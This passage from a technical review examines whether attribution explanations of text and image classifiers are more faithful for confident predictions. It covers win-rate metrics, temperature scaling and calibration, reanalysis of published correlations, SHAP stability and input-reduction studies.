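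Biswas replaced the deletion curves with a rank correlation. The method divides an image into 64 patches, removes one at a time, and checks whether the probability changes most for the patches with the highest Grad-CAM scores. Compressing the probabilities does not change the order of the patches. Measured this way, faithfulness rose with the detector's competence.

The win rate in ICE works similarly. For one input and one operator, the rationale beats a random set exactly when the model gives it a higher probability, as long as p(x) is larger than p(∅). With two classes, that probability is σ(m / T), which rises with the margin m at every temperature T. So if the rationale has the larger margin, it wins at T = 0.5, T = 1 and T = 2, and neither the win rate nor the p-value changes. This explains why, as Basu and Chakraborty note, the win rate stays stable even when the denominator of the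 normalised score is small.

Unlike the win rate, the effect size that ICE reports changes with temperature. If the rationale alone has a margin of 3 and three random sets have margins of 0, 1 and 2, the win rate is 100% at any temperature, but the effect size rises from 1.0 at T = 0.5 to 1.6 at T = 1 and 2.1 at T = 2.

The guarantee fails with three or more classes, where a new temperature can reorder two inputs. Suppose the rationale alone gives class probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, and a random set gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The rationale scores higher at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 its probability for the predicted class is 0.55 and the random set's is 0.67. Ranking the sets by the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit would solve this, because temperature divides every such margin by the same number.

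Averaging over operators before comparing, as the full ICE procedure does, can also break the guarantee. For example, a rationale might leave a margin of 4 under deletion and 0 under retrieval infill, while a random set leaves 1.5 under both. At T = 1 the average probabilities are 0.74 for the rationale and 0.82 for the random set. At T = 2 they are 0.69 and 0.68, so the ranking reverses. Basu and Chakraborty mostly report each operator separately, which avoids the problem.

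The normalised score also fails when the predicted class has a lower probability on the full text than on the empty text, because the denominator is then negative and reverses every comparison. With p(x) = 0.60 and p(∅) = 0.70, a rationale that gets 0.66 has a normalised score of 0.4, while a random set that gets 0.62 has 0.8. In a two-class model, the win rate is still the same at every temperature, but it is reversed. This can happen only when the confidence is below p(∅), so it would make good explanations look anti-faithful mainly among unconfident predictions. Comparing the unnormalised probabilities avoids the reversal.

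Even a correctly computed win rate counts a lead of 0.0001 in probability the same as a lead of 0.3. On a long review full of praise, every random set may keep the probability above 0.999, and the rationale can still win 90% of the comparisons by negligible margins. A high win rate for a confident prediction is therefore easier to interpret alongside the fall in log-odds, which shows whether the winning words made much difference.

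## Comparing confident with unconfident predictions

Researchers can test whether confident predictions have more faithful explanations by using a faithfulness score that does not depend on the shape of the softmax function. A direct test on GPT-2 was too small to answer the question. Larger studies have measured how well explanation methods agree with each other, how stable their scores are, or how sensible their explanations look to people. A method can do well on any of these measures without being faithful.

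### Designing a fair comparison

The comparison requires the model's confidence and a faithfulness score for the explanation on every input. An average over a dataset, such as the fall in accuracy after masking the top words of every text, doesn't show how faithfulness varies between inputs. The win rate, the share of random word sets that the rationale beats, can be computed for each input, and temperature scaling doesn't change it in a two-class model.

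A win rate based on 50 random sets has a standard error of about 7 points when the true value is 60%. If the true win rates of different inputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, this noise weakens a correlation with confidence by only about 6%. The number of inputs matters more. A researcher needs about 190 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1.

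The researcher can then sort the predictions into bins by confidence or calculate a correlation. Trained networks are often so confident that bins of equal width hold very different numbers of predictions. If 800 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.9 and only 20 fall between 0.5 and 0.6, the average win rate is about six times as uncertain in the low bin as in the high bin. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this, but the confidence in each of the top few bins may round to 1.00, so labeling the bins by logit margin is better.

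A rank correlation uses every input and, with two classes, gives the same result for probabilities and margins. But it can miss a relationship that changes direction. If the average win rate is 75% at low and high confidence and 55% in between, the correlation may be close to zero even though the win rate varies with confidence. Reporting both the bins and the correlation takes no extra runs of the model.

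A gap between confident and unconfident predictions can also come from other differences between them, such as text length. Suppose the win rate is 55% on short texts and 85% on long ones, regardless of the model's confidence. If 80 of 100 confident predictions are about long texts, and 80 of 100 unconfident ones are about short texts, the average win rates are 79% and 61%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from length. The task can have the same effect, and so can correctness, because confident predictions are more often right. Controlling for these differences means comparing predictions within one dataset, among texts of similar length, and separately for right and wrong answers.

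Which controls to apply depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether confidence itself affects faithfulness needs all of them. A doctor reading a heat map knows the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is right, so the useful figure for the doctor is the difference in faithfulness between confident and unconfident predictions without a control for correctness. That difference holds only for patients like those in the test.

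### Fourteen prompts for GPT-2

In an appendix to their paper on ICE, Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the same tasks in 14 different wordings. There were five prompts for SST-2 and three each for IMDB (long film reviews), AG News (four news topics) and e-SNLI (sentence pairs). For each prompt, they report the model's accuracy, its average confidence and the win rates of attention and gradient scores. These eight rows include the highest and lowest win rates for both methods:

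| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy | Average confidence | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 52% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| SST-2, minimal | 59% | 65.2% | 43.4% | 55.2% |
| IMDB, rating | 2% | 63.1% | 34.8% | 33.2% |
| IMDB, yes/no | 20% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| AG News, minimal | 65% | 79.2% | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| e-SNLI, standard | 31% | 77.0% | 63.7% | 14.7% |
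| e-SNLI, verb | 31% | 88.9% | 95.5% | 24.0% |
| e-SNLI, T/F/U | 34% | 56.4% | 65.9% | 68.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that confidence does not predict faithfulness. They plot the 14 points but give no correlation coefficient. One can calculate it from their published table, and the result depends heavily on which prompts go in:

| Prompts included in the calculation | Confidence and attention win rate | Confidence and gradient win rate |
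|---|---|---|
| All 14 | +0.54 | −0.48 |
| All except the e-SNLI "verb" prompt | +0.20 | −0.27 |
| All except the three e-SNLI prompts | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| All 14, after subtracting each dataset's average | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Without e-SNLI, after subtracting each dataset's average | +0.11 | +0.43 |

The correlations in the top row depend heavily on a few prompts. Higher confidence goes with more faithful attention scores and less faithful gradient scores, roughly as one would expect if high confidence damaged gradients but did not affect attention. However, leaving out a single prompt reduces the attention correlation from 0.54 to 0.20, and leaving out e-SNLI turns the gradient correlation positive. On e-SNLI, the two confident prompts have very low gradient win rates and the unconfident one has a high rate, a pattern no other dataset shows.

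Fourteen data points are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.01 to 0.83 for attention and from −0.81 to 0.07 for gradients. Prompts for the same dataset share the same kind of text, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The figures are compatible with anything from a negligible relationship to a strong one, so "does not predict" is too firm a conclusion. They do show that the prompt's wording can matter a great deal even when confidence barely changes. The standard and minimal prompts for SST-2 differ by less than four points in confidence but by 29 points in attention win rate.

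Some of that difference may be noise. In the main experiments, GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 60.6% on SST-2 and 44.0% on IMDB, compared with 72.7% and 60.2% for the standard prompts in the appendix. If the main experiments used those same prompts, two measurements of the same win rate differ by 12 points on SST-2 and 16 on IMDB. On AG News and e-SNLI, the two measurements are within half a point of each other.

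The main problem is that each point is an average over many inputs, and adding more prompts wouldn't fix it. The trend across averages can be the reverse of the trend among the inputs for each prompt. Suppose that with prompt A, the explanations win 70% of comparisons at a confidence of 0.60 and 80% at 0.80. With prompt B, they win 40% at 0.80 and 50% at 0.95. Under both prompts, the more confident predictions have the more faithful explanations. But if each prompt has equal numbers of inputs at its two levels, A averages 75% at a confidence of 0.70 and B averages 45% at 0.875, so a chart of the averages slopes steeply down. The averages could therefore mislead a user who wants to know which heat maps to trust, because that user works with one prompt and many inputs.

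Confidence values also aren't directly comparable across the four datasets. The lowest possible value is 50% on SST-2, which has two classes, and 25% on AG News, which has four, so a confidence of 60% is near the minimum on SST-2 but well above it on AG News. Subtracting each dataset's average partly corrects for this, but it leaves only two to four prompts' worth of information per dataset.

Low accuracy is a further concern, because findings from a model that can't do the task may not carry over to one that can. On e-SNLI, where guessing would get about 33% right, GPT-2 was right 31% of the time with the "verb" prompt, while its confidence averaged 88.9%. It may have given almost every sentence pair the same answer because of how the prompt was phrased, in which case a ranking of the words would have little to explain. An accuracy of 2% on IMDB is far below guessing and suggests a fault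 in the prompt, the sample or the way the program read the answers.

A much better test would correlate the model's probability with the win rate across individual inputs. This would need almost no extra computation, because ICE already calculates both for every input. The main experiments cover seven models and four English datasets with up to 500 inputs each, which gives up to 14,000 pairs for each explanation method. Basu and Chakraborty used individual inputs to compare faithfulness with human annotations, with between 351 and 493 inputs per correlation. The same analysis with confidence in place of the annotations would have enough inputs to detect a correlation of about 0.15 in each combination of model and dataset.

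### Whether attributions reveal confidence

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) asked the reverse question, whether one can infer a model's confidence from its attributions. They call this property confidence indication. They reasoned that a model with strong evidence for one class should give the relevant words high scores for that class and low scores for the others, while a model without such evidence should give no word a high score for any class.

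They computed a separate attribution for each class. With two classes, they subtracted each word's score for the other class from its score for the predicted class and added up the differences:

D = Σⱼ (score of word j for the predicted class − score of word j for the other class)

With three classes, the study used the largest, smallest and average difference. A logistic regression then predicted the model's confidence from these numbers, and the average absolute error measured how accurate the predictions were.

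The experiments covered e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network five times each. They compared gradient methods with three methods that perturb the input: LIME, occlusion (removing one word at a time) and Shapley sampling. Shapley sampling uses a limited number of word combinations to estimate a word's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output when added to every possible combination of the other words. They did not test attention.

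For BERT on e-SNLI, the regression predicted confidence with an average error between 0.07 and 0.08 for most methods, but it could have achieved a small error by predicting the average every time, because BERT was very confident on almost all inputs. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeated the unconfident examples in the regression's training data until every confidence interval was equally common, which raised the errors and made the differences between methods clearer. The table lists these errors with the paper's faithfulness scores. Each faithfulness score is the area under a deletion curve, which tracks the model's performance as mask tokens replace the top-ranked words, so lower is better.

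| Method (BERT, e-SNLI) | Error in predicting confidence | Faithfulness area |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.158 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.224 | 55.2 |
| Gradient times input, averaged within each word | 0.242 | 57.0 |
| Gradient times input, vector length | 0.258 | 37.1 |
| Plain gradient, vector length | 0.259 | 38.0 |
| Random scores | 0.276 | 56.1 |

Indicating confidence is clearly a different property from faithfulness. The methods that indicated confidence best were no more faithful than random scores, and the two most faithful methods indicated confidence hardly better than random scores did.

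Arithmetic explains much of the success of Shapley sampling. Exact Shapley values for a class add up to the model's probability for the full text minus its probability for the blank baseline. Write p(x) and p(∅) for those two probabilities of the predicted class. With two classes, the formula above then gives

D = (p(x) − p(∅)) − ((1 − p(x)) − (1 − p(∅))) = 2(p(x) − p(∅)).

The baseline probability is roughly the same for all texts with the same predicted class, so D mostly restates the confidence. This would still be true if the scores were shuffled among the words, which would destroy any faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues similarly say they expected perturbation methods to do well, because these methods compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence.

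One gradient method benefits in the same way. For the convolutional network on film reviews, gradient times input had an error of 0.071 when the scores were averaged within each word and 0.130 when they were vector lengths. This network is piecewise linear, so the products of gradient and input add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. Averaging within each word divides that sum by a fixed number, so the regression can recover nearly the exact logit difference. Vector lengths discard the signs, so they no longer add up to the logit. The averaged scores were the best indicator of confidence, but they were worse than random scores at finding the words that mattered, with a faithfulness area of 62.1 compared with 49.3.

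The reasoning behind the test also has a gap, because a model can be unsure either when a text contains no strong evidence or when its evidence conflicts. For the review "gorgeous but tedious", a faithful explanation would give both adjectives large scores with opposite signs. A heat map that shows only the size of the scores could look as vivid for this review as for one full of praise.

The study's faithfulness scores can't show whether explanations are more faithful for confident predictions, because each score covers a whole test set. The study does point to a practical problem with making that comparison. Most predictions of a fine-tuned BERT model have confidence in a narrow band near 1, so a comparison that ignores this will include almost no unconfident predictions.

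### Agreement between methods

If several explanation methods pick out the same words, one might trust them more. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) found that methods agreed less on inputs that were easy for a model than on harder ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a recurrent network with attention on four two-class tasks: SST-2, IMDB, telling subjective from objective sentences about films (SUBJ), and telling questions about people from questions about things (TREC). They compared integrated gradients with three related explanation methods, DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, but did not include attention scores.

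The measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation, averaged over all pairs of methods. Earlier studies had used rank correlations, which can be misleading when most words hardly matter. In one of the paper's examples, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

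They sorted inputs by how often the model classified them correctly over five rounds of training. Easy inputs were right all five times, ambiguous ones two or three times, and hard ones never. These are the average correlations between methods for ordinary training, which appear to be for DistilBERT:

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
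| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Agreement was highest on the ambiguous inputs in all four datasets. These groups match levels of confidence only roughly, because the sorting used the training history. An easy input usually has a high probability for its predicted class and an ambiguous one has a probability near 0.5, but a hard input can be wrong with any level of confidence. Many hard inputs are probably confident errors, since the model got them wrong in every round. If so, methods agree less on confident predictions whether right or wrong, and correctness does not explain the difference in agreement.

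Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy inputs contain many separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient for the prediction. Changing one word would then hardly affect the output, leaving little signal for gradient-based methods. As evidence, they measured how strongly the network's internal summary of the text responds to small changes in the input. This sensitivity correlated at −0.39 with the probability of the correct class, averaged over training. The summary is computed before the final layer, so the flatness of the softmax can't explain this correlation. The low sensitivity looks more like the saturation that Miglani and colleagues found in image networks.

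Flatness cannot fully explain the difference between the groups. Jukić and colleagues also trained versions of the models with a penalty that kept each word's internal representation close to its original embedding. In those models, the link between sensitivity and the training history vanished, yet ambiguous inputs still had the highest agreement in every dataset. Agreement also rose sharply with the penalty. On SST-2, it increased from 0.24 to 0.57 for easy inputs and from 0.36 to 0.63 for ambiguous ones.

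The measure of agreement may partly explain this result. A Pearson correlation is high when both methods give the same word a far larger score than the rest, as with "great" in the example above. If ten words of praise should get nearly equal scores, small differences between the methods determine the correlation, which can be close to zero even when both attributions are nearly right. Texts with plenty of evidence would then show low agreement without any loss of faithfulness. Comparing texts whose scores are equally concentrated would test this explanation.

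Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. On the recurrent network, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00 because they do almost the same calculation, so they would also make the same mistakes. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can check. Disagreement is somewhat more informative, because when two methods claim to rank the words by the same kind of influence and give very different rankings, at least one must be wrong. Read this way, their results are a reason to be more careful with explanations of confident predictions.

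### Stability across repeated runs

Some explanation methods use random sampling, so they can give a different answer each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this in SHAP, a widely used tool that estimates Shapley values. To see how a model would respond without a feature, SHAP replaces that feature's value with values from a sample of other cases, called the background. A different background sample can change the scores.

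In their opening example, a model confidently rejects a loan applicant, Alice. One run of SHAP ranks the amount of credit, existing credit lines and length of the loan as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and application gives three different ones: savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

Hwang and colleagues used four tabular datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. They trained several kinds of model, from decision trees to transformers, and ran SHAP five times per case with 100 background rows each time. They then compared "certain" cases, with a predicted probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with "uncertain" cases, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving out the cases in between makes any difference easier to see but hides how the results change as confidence rises.

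Explanations were generally less stable for unconfident predictions. The top features for confident predictions still often changed by about as much as the paper's randomised reference rankings, or more. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about missed loan payments, explanations for several kinds of model were less stable for confident predictions than for unconfident ones. Explanations were also least stable overall on this dataset. For a transformer, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in only 70% of runs, compared with 96 to 97% on the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset.

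A likely reason for the reversal is that SHAP explains the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on payments. If the average prediction is 0.07, the scores for a confident prediction of 0.03 add up to −0.04 across ten features, while those for an uncertain prediction of 0.50 add up to 0.43. Small sampling errors can easily reorder the features in the confident case. In the income dataset, where 43.7% of people are in the positive class, the scores add up to about 0.53 for a confident prediction of 0.97 and 0.06 for an uncertain one of 0.50. Hwang and colleagues also point to small gaps between the scores of confident predictions, but they did not test whether class balance causes the pattern.

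The choice of measure matters here too. When the comparison used the sizes of the scores instead of the order of the features, almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference amount. On Give Me Some Credit, as many as 65% of pairs did for the top three features. A confident prediction with very small scores can look stable by one measure and unstable by the other.

Explanations can also be stable without being faithful, as the same paper shows. Replacing the random background with 100 representative cases chosen by K-means clustering made SHAP much more stable. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features then differed from those of a run with the full training data by more than the reference amount in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with random backgrounds.

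Raw attention and plain gradients involve no sampling, so for a fixed model and input they give the same result on every run, apart from rounding. They would therefore get a perfect stability score at every level of confidence, even for a heat map that highlights uninformative words such as "a" and "movie". The result for SHAP is relevant to gradient methods only when they add randomness, as Grad-SHAP does with random baselines.

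### Plausibility under noise

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) comes closest to the design at the start of this section. It gives each input one score and controls for correctness, but the score measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Plausibility here is how well an attribution ranks the words that human annotators marked as important.

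They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to classify sentiment or detect hate speech. They then tested four gradient methods, including integrated gradients and gradient times input. They measured uncertainty with the entropy of the class probabilities and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts switched off and checks how uncertain the combined prediction is. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to capture uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, rather than from ambiguity in the text.

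To get a wide range of uncertainty, they damaged the test inputs in seven ways, changing 5% to 95% of the words. Some changes were realistic, such as synonyms and typing errors. Others replaced words with mask tokens or with "l33t" spellings, which swap letters for digits. They calculated rank correlations between uncertainty and plausibility across individual inputs, using only those the model classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified inputs removes the problem with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer, which produces sensible heat maps only when the model is right.

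Explanations of uncertain predictions were not necessarily implausible. For models exposed to noise during training, uncertainty could have a moderate positive correlation with plausibility, so that the *less* certain predictions had explanations closer to the human annotations. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that such models may be better at identifying the important words when they are uncertain. Another possibility is that a confident model has many clues available and need not use the ones people marked, while an uncertain one has to rely on the few obvious words that remain.

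On average across a dataset, more damage to the text lowered accuracy, made explanations less plausible and raised uncertainty, but uncertainty rose too slowly. Rewriting words in l33t sharply reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 while hardly changing either uncertainty measure. A rule that hides heat maps below some level of confidence would still show them in many of these cases.

The SST-2 test set has only 62 inputs with word-by-word annotations, so a correlation needs to be above about 0.25 in size to stand out from chance. The other two datasets have 1,659 and 1,142. When Marjanović and colleagues damaged the text by masking the annotated words first, they also removed the words that a plausible explanation should highlight, so plausibility could fall for that reason alone, regardless of any change in the model's uncertainty. The correlations on undamaged text avoid this problem, and they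 showed broadly similar patterns.

These results don't translate directly into faithfulness, since Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between human annotations and win rates on e-SNLI. If anything, the positive correlations are a reason to be careful about judging heat maps by eye. A sensible-looking map doesn't indicate that the model was confident, and the map for a confident prediction may look odd but still describe the model correctly.

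### Explanations that language models write themselves

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and some evidence links confidence with the faithfulness of these explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For some models, explanations helped more when the model stated higher confidence. However, the model generates its stated confidence as text, so it may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

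Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence in their explanations was not a reliable guide to faithfulness. They got better results by rephrasing the question or sampling again and checking how much the explanation changed, since more consistent explanations tended to be more faithful. For gradient explanations, rephrasing the input could provide a similar check, but repeating a plain gradient calculation can't, because it returns the same scores every time.

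## Changing the model's confidence and testing again

A model's confident and unconfident predictions are on different inputs, so comparing them can't rule out every other difference between those inputs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the model's confidence on the same input and testing the explanation again. Researchers have done this by retraining a model, rescaling its outputs or removing some of its layers. The faithfulness scores usually changed, but it is much less clear that the explanations got better or worse.

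### What has to stay fixed

Ideally, the test changes only the model's confidence and keeps the input, the predicted class, the perturbation operator, the rationale length and whatever the model relies on the same. Temperature scaling comes closest to this because it rescales the logits and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, and removing layers changes the computation. After either change, the model may rely on different words, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

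Even temperature scaling can affect the result in two ways. Many methods compute an explanation from the model's probabilities, and most tests then use the same probabilities to score it. Separating the two effects takes four measurements:

| | Scored with the original probabilities | Scored with the rescaled probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the original probabilities | Starting point | Only the scoring has changed |
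| Explanation from the rescaled probabilities | Only the explanation has changed | Both have changed |

If the bottom left cell has a better score than the top left cell, the explanation itself has improved. Experiments usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes the two effects.

For raw attention and rollout, the two rows are identical because a temperature applied to the final logits doesn't change the attention weights. If calibration changes the comprehensiveness of an attention explanation, the change comes entirely from the scoring.

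### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the *least* important words from a text, the opposite of the usual deletion test. Their procedure, input reduction, scores each word by how far the probability of the model's answer would fall without it, approximated with gradient times input. It removes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the rest, and repeats while the model's answer stays the same. A beam search over different removal orders looks for the shortest text that still produces that answer.

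They used recurrent networks on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging sentence pairs (SNLI) and answering questions about a picture (VQA). One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortened the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the usual formula, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, so it counts as an excellent rationale by this measure.

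People could not make sense of most of the shortened texts. When asked to choose between a shortened text and one with the same number of randomly chosen words, they preferred each about half the time on SQuAD and SNLI.

Feng and colleagues blame the model more than the explanation. In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named a different practice ground for each team. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence hardly changed. A heat map that gave "Broncos" a low score would have described this model correctly. The model had never learned to be unsure about meaningless questions because its training data contained none.

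Overfitting late in training does not explain the problem, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier gave similar results. Patterns in the data may be part of the cause. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Some of the remaining words may therefore be real clues to how people wrote the dataset, even if they look like nonsense.

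To make the models less confident on shortened texts, Feng and colleagues trained them further to maximise

Σ ln p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃)).

The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct answer y on ordinary examples x. The second rewards high entropy H, meaning an undecided output, on shortened examples x̃. The constant λ was 0.001 or smaller.

| Task | Average words left, before | Average words left, after | Human score on shortened text, before | Human score on shortened text, after |
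|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI | 1.5 | 2.2 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 2.9 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

(The human scores for SNLI cover pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.) The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. Training on randomly shortened texts did not bring the same improvement, so the choice of texts mattered.

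The experiment shows that retraining can change how a model responds to fragments. It doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful, because the measures of success were the length of the remaining text and whether people could use it, which are both closer to plausibility. Retraining also changes the model, which may need more words because it now relies on more words.

Temperature scaling would not have had this effect. Input reduction stops only when the model's answer would change, and a new temperature never changes the answer. Temperature scaling could lower the 0.91 confidence for "did", but "did" would still be enough to get the same answer.

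### Shuffled attention in a film recommender

In *Model Explanations under Calibration*, Jain and Madhyastha (2019) studied attention in a film recommender. (This Jain is not the co-author of *Attention is not Explanation*.) The model predicts whether a user has interacted with a film, and its attention weights show which of the user's earlier films counted most. A website could turn these weights into an explanation such as "recommended because you watched film 1254".

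Jain and Madhyastha trained the model on MovieLens, a set of one million film ratings, and found it overconfident. They then shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each test case and recorded the average absolute change in the output. The more confident the prediction, the less the shuffling changed it. They conclude that attention explanations become less reliable when predictions are overconfident.

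That conclusion doesn't follow, because they measured changes in probability, and the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 1. If shuffling lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.73 falls by 0.109, while one of 0.99 falls by only 0.006. Measuring changes in log-odds would show whether any of the trend remains.

They retrained the model with a loss that gives both classes equal weight, since the training data had four negative examples for every positive one. The new model was considerably more sensitive to shuffling, and they read this as a sign of more reliable explanations. Its recommendations were slightly worse, with a hit ratio of 68.6% compared with 70.4%. But balancing the classes generally moves the predicted probabilities away from the true class frequencies, which were one positive to 99 negatives in the test set, so it is not a calibration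 method. If it also made the model less confident, that alone would make shuffling change the probabilities more.

Jain and Madhyastha also trained the original model with ten different random seeds and compared the 10% of films with the most attention. For confident positive predictions, the average Jaccard index (the number of shared films divided by the number in either set) was about 0.5. For two sets of equal size, this means about two thirds of the films in each set are also in the other. The copies have different weights and may really rely on different films, though a user may find it unsettling to get different reasons from two copies of the same recommender. The comparison included no calibrated model, so it can't show that miscalibration caused the instability.

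### Calibrating image classifiers

A cleaner experiment applies temperature scaling to an already trained network. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) tested this on image classifiers of several designs, using three datasets that cover everyday objects, food and birds. It also tested Dirichlet calibration, which multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a matrix and can change the predicted class. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.04.

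Scafarto and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that perturb the image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest smooth mask that makes the class probability drop sharply. RISE covers parts of the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class probability that remains. To test each method, they blurred the most important pixels first and plotted the class probability as a deletion curve, using 2,500 images per dataset. Because calibration lowers the starting probability, they divided each curve by its first value.

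After calibration, Meaningful Perturbation and RISE had better deletion scores, while the scores of the two gradient methods hardly changed. Calibration also had little effect in early trials with Grad-CAM and two other methods that use the network's internals.

Dividing by the starting value doesn't remove the effect of temperature on the score. Suppose a two-class model has a logit margin of 5 on the full image, and that removing pixels in a fixed order lowers it to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The order never changes here, so the heat map cannot have improved, but the area under the rescaled curve still depends on temperature:

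| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

At a low temperature, the probability stays close to 1 until late in the curve. At a high temperature, it starts near 0.5 and can fall only a little. The best score therefore comes at a temperature in between.

In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation at a range of temperatures on two CIFAR-100 networks and found the lowest deletion area at the temperature that calibrated the model. They take this as a clear link between calibration and faithfulness. Temperature's effect on the deletion area calculation can produce the same U-shape even when the heat map is fixed, but this doesn't explain why the minimum falls at the calibrated temperature.

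Two other findings suggest that the improvement was partly real. Random heat maps gave similar curves before and after calibration, but if only the scoring had changed, their curves would probably have moved too. Scafarto and colleagues also measured how often each method beat a random heat map on the same model. That rate rose in all but one case, and changing the temperature affects it much less than it affects the area itself.

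Meaningful Perturbation should also change, because it minimises the sum of the mask's size, its roughness and the remaining class probability. When the probability is near 1, small changes to the mask barely lower it, so the other two terms dominate the search. Raising the temperature makes the probability respond to the mask again. Giving the probability more weight in the sum would probably have a similar effect, but Scafarto and colleagues did not tune these settings. The benefit may therefore come from a better-balanced search and have little to do with calibration itself.

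### Miscalibration on perturbed inputs

A model that is well calibrated on whole photographs can be badly calibrated on photographs with half the patches blacked out, and perturbation methods mostly use images of the second kind. Decker, Tresp and Buettner examined this problem and proposed a remedy called ReCalX in two papers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) and then the longer *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025).

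Their calibration error differs from the ECE. It takes all the inputs that receive a given output f(X), and compares that output with the actual class frequencies among them:

CE(f) = E[D(P(Y | f(X)) ‖ f(X))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a two-class model always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, the error is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43.

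ReCalX sorts perturbed inputs into bins by the share of features removed, for example 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and fits a separate temperature for each bin. It chooses the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability on average. In the experiments, 200 labelled examples with ten perturbed copies each were enough to fit the temperature for a bin. The table shows the largest calibration error at any perturbation level for four image models when black patches replaced parts of the picture.

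| Model | No calibration | One temperature, fitted on intact images | One temperature per level (ReCalX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped three of the models but made the vision transformer (ViT) worse. This can happen if a model is slightly underconfident on intact images and overconfident on damaged ones. The best temperature for intact images is then below 1, which raises confidence on the damaged images even further. Brom and Weigang note more generally that a single temperature doesn't work equally well at all confidence levels or when the inputs change.

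### Two theorems

Decker and colleagues give two theorems that connect calibration errors to explanations. The first is about how useful a set of features S is across a whole dataset. Write f_S for the model when it sees only the features in S and a perturbation replaces the rest, and f_∅ for the model when it sees none. The loss on an input is −ln of the probability given to the true class. The predictive power v(S) is the amount by which the average loss falls when the model gets to see S. The theorem splits it into three parts:

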